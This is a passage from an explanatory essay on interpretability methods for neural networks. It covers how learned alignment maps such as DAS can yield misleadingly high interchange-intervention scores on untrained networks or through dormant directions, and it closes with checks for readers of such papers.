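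Swapping the first coordinate gives (0.72, 0.31), which no ordinary run produces, so we can choose which activation vector it stands for. We can pick a vector that makes the later layers output "Pete", which fits the position model, or one that makes them output "Ann", which fits the word model. We can do the same for every other swap without using any vector twice, because there are only countably many possible swaps and uncountably many vectors that lead to each answer.

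Both causal models then have a perfect IIA on the same network, although they make opposite predictions for this swap. The network only has to be able to output each name, because the map determines which one it outputs. With such a map, every algorithm that solves the task passes the test, whereas Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for their XOR networks under ordinary alignments.

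### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They compared three kinds: a selection of individual neurons, a rotation, and a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations in complicated ways.

In their first task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons compared two pairs of objects. With a rotation as the map, the IIA of the causal model that stores both matches fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so whether the network appears to have combined the two matches by the third layer depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even in the untrained network, whose answers were no better than chance.

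The exception was a causal model that stores the first object and leaves the whole comparison to the last step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the first object was still recoverable from the activations but that the map was too small to use it. A map of limited size therefore can't fit every causal model, even where the theorem guarantees that some map would.

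The second task was to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Sutter and colleagues swapped activations in the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With the reversible map, IIA was perfect in untrained models of every size. The causal model could be aligned even with the 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task, though their IIA was lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder for the map to use.

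The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, but its proof suggests why they can still score well. A swap creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, so the network's wrong answers on ordinary texts don't constrain how the map handles that combination.

The 410M model began to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including at the start. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later. The IIA of a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. The eight-layer map's IIA therefore does not reflect what the model had learned, as the rotation's IIA does.

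### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could find it from limited examples or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. Their trained maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences. A map that has learned how the network represents "the second name is repeated" shouldn't depend on the names, so this failure suggests that the maps had partly memorised them.

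Restricting the map to rotations also blocks the proof, since a rotation can't send each combination of coordinates to any point we choose. But the restriction assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks don't, including recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. The dilemma in their title is that a rotation may miss a variable the network uses, while a flexible map may find one it doesn't use, and nobody has a principled rule for how flexible the map should be.

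Researchers had the same argument about probing and never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear view because the rotation's IIA tracked the 410M model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally.

Rotations can also fit random networks if the vectors are wide enough. Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on untrained networks whose input had 16 numbers. DAS achieved nothing when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose as the hidden layer became orders of magnitude wider than the input. They took this as a check that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That reading is generous for the wide networks, and Arora and colleagues' finding that DAS had an effect in an untrained Pythia model also counts against it.

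### An illusion with a single direction

Even a single direction, the simplest map DAS can learn, can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the expected output by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

Suppose that one component of a network has two activations, $(h_1,h_2)$. The first is 1 if the queried food is in clause 1 and −1 if it is in clause 2, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, and would favour "Pete" if it were positive and "Ann" if it were negative, but it is always 0 on ordinary texts. On those texts, the component therefore has no influence, and the network chooses the name using other components.

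The original input, with the food in clause 2, gives (−1, 0), and the counterfactual input gives (1, 0). Swapping $h_1$ has no effect because nothing reads it. Swapping $h_2$ has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Swapping both has no effect either. Now take the diagonal direction $d=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two vectors differ by (2, 0), so the swap adds

$$d\,d^\top\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

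and the network continues from (0, 1). The second activation is now positive, and the network is pushed towards "Pete", as the position model predicts. The reverse swap gives (0, −1) and pushes it towards "Ann". A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal stores the clause number and that the network uses it.

Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ a disconnected direction and $h_2$ a dormant one. They expect such pairs to be common in the feed-forward parts of transformers. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward part computes 3,072 activations and multiplies them by a matrix to get 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the output, and some of them are likely to vary with whatever the researcher is looking for.

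They tested this on the names task, using a variable that records which name is repeated. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name mover heads, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes almost nothing. They used DAS to find one direction in that feed-forward part and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name, and how often the network then predicted the other name. A reduction of more than 100% means the average difference favoured the other name.

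| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward part: reduction | Other name chosen | Residual stream: reduction | Other name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward layer, swapping the whole vector slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but swapping one direction removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the effect. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the name movers can't read made little difference to the effect.

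The residual stream direction also passed a test that didn't depend on how well it changed the output. Makelov and colleagues calculated which change in the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with that change, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because, at the last token, every signal from an earlier layer has to pass through it.

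The illusion appeared on test sentences whose names, objects, places and templates differed from those in the training sentences, so it isn't ordinary overfitting. Even after replacing the feed-forward weights with random matrices, the researchers found a direction with a stronger effect than before. They saw the same pattern in factual recall. Swapping one direction in GPT-2 XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the whole vector of feed-forward activations did almost nothing.

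### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that the test for a disconnected part can rule out a direction that everyone considers genuine.

Wu and colleagues use Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden activations are $(x,0,x)$, and its output is $2h_2+h_3$. The activation $h_3$ is the obvious carrier of $x$, but its direction has a disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5, swapping in the counterfactual $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5. After Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part, the swap raises the output only to 1.8, an increase of 0.8, or 20% of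 the original effect.

This calculation depends on the length of the vector that remains after the removal. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction with a vector of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 again and $h_3$ passes, but so does the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than $h_3$ keeps. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network, though not quite for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating its hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

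Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the direction in the feed-forward part changed the network's choice only 4.2% of the time. They would treat an IIA that low as a failure to find anything, and they report IIAs of around 85% in their own work on a larger model. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components of the names circuit contribute to the same signal, so a single component that shifts the log odds by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

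These details stem from a disagreement about what a zero effect means. In the two-dimensional example, we can describe the component by its two diagonals, $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. Both vary with the clause number, but they push the output in opposite directions, so their effects cancel on every ordinary text. We could say that the component uses the clause number twice and cancels it, or that it doesn't use it at all. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward part between two communicating components contains such a cancelling pair.

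The result for the whole vector seems to me to rule out the feed-forward direction as an explanation of how GPT-2 chooses a name on ordinary sentences, because later layers receive only the net effect. The direction still correctly predicts what one particular edit will do.

### Comparing a learned part with the whole vector

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turned this comparison into a general test. If swapping a learned part of a vector has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, the rest of the vector must have been reducing the effect, and training has selected a part that avoids this reduction.

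To see when this happens, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' vectors, and suppose that the logit difference changes by $w\cdot\Delta$ when we swap the whole vector. Swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. The largest possible value is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta+\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big),$$

which we get when $d$ points halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. It exceeds the effect of the whole swap unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. In the example with the dormant activation, they are at right angles, so the whole swap has no effect and the diagonal does. If instead $\Delta$ is (1, 0) and $w$ is (1, 1), the whole swap has an effect of 1. The halfway direction adds (0.854, 0.354), for an effect of 1.207. It transfers slightly less of the first activation but also moves the second one, which was the same in both runs.

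Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last token's vector after the final layer, where swapping the whole vector has the same effect on the answer as replacing the text. They had found 1,124 cases where some single direction could exceed this effect, and usual DAS training exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times that of the whole swap, depending on the model. When they trained the same directions to match the effect of replacing the text, rather than to maximise the probability of the predicted answer, the median difference from that effect was only 3%.

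In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though swapping the whole vector had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. The excess of DAS's effect over the whole-vector swap fell by 58% when Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention fixed, so much of it came from changes in where later heads attended.

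These results are about effect size, but they also matter for faithfulness scores. Suppose a causal model makes a one-hot prediction of "Pete", and swapping the whole vector gives "Pete" a probability of 0.9. The JSS is 0.95. If a learned direction pushes the probability to 0.99, the JSS rises to 0.995, although the network never assigns a probability that high on its own. IIA can also rise, because a stronger push corrects some of the network's mistakes. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes had an IIA above the network's accuracy.

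Changing the training target helps only in part. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested CDAS, a variant of DAS that trains the swap to reproduce the counterfactual run's whole next-token distribution. At the final layer, its median effect was close to that of the whole swap. But inside the smaller models, it still changed the output at 3,720 places where the whole swap had no significant positive effect. The trained swap's effect was much closer to the whole swap's when it was trained to match the whole swap's effect at the same place.

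A direction whose effect exceeds the whole vector's isn't necessarily wrong. In Makelov and colleagues' results, the residual stream direction that they validated also exceeds the whole vector, at 140.7% versus 123.6%. And the whole vector is a fair reference only if swapping all of it should produce the predicted answer. If a vector stores both the clause number and the queried food, and the researcher wants to change only one of them, swapping the whole vector replaces both. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect that the whole vector doesn't produce should count as an illusion.

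### Checks to ask for

A reader of a paper that uses a learned alignment can first check whether the alignment was scored on inputs that weren't used in training. New sentences built from the same names are a weak test, as Sutter and colleagues' results show, so the names, objects and sentence templates should all be new. Such a test exposes a map that has memorised its training inputs, but it doesn't expose a dormant pathway, which can work equally well on new sentences. It also doesn't reliably remove the excess of the learned alignment's score over the score from swapping the whole vector. On new templates for the names task, DAS still scored higher than the whole swap in all 13 of Tanyel and Ayvaz's cases with two names, although in some other tasks changing the template removed the excess.

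The second request is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same kind of map, number of training pairs and number of attempts. An IIA of 0.95 is informative if the untrained copy reaches 0.55, but not if it reaches 0.93. A large gap shows that training made the variable easier to find, but not that the network uses it as the causal model describes.

The paper should also report how complex the map is. For DAS, this means the number of directions swapped, the size of the vector, and the number of layers and random starts tried. For a non-linear map, it includes the map's own number of layers and their width. Scores for several maps, from single neurons to the most flexible one, are more useful than one score. If only the most flexible map gives a good match, and it matches the untrained network equally well, the score is evidence about the map rather than about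 what the network learned.

Finally, swapping the whole vector at the same place takes only a few extra runs. If the whole vector should carry the predicted answer but swapping it has no effect, a successful learned direction needs further evidence to show that the network uses it. Makelov and colleagues' comparison with the direction that the name movers read is a good example of such evidence, because it draws on how later components work and not on the output that DAS was trained to change.
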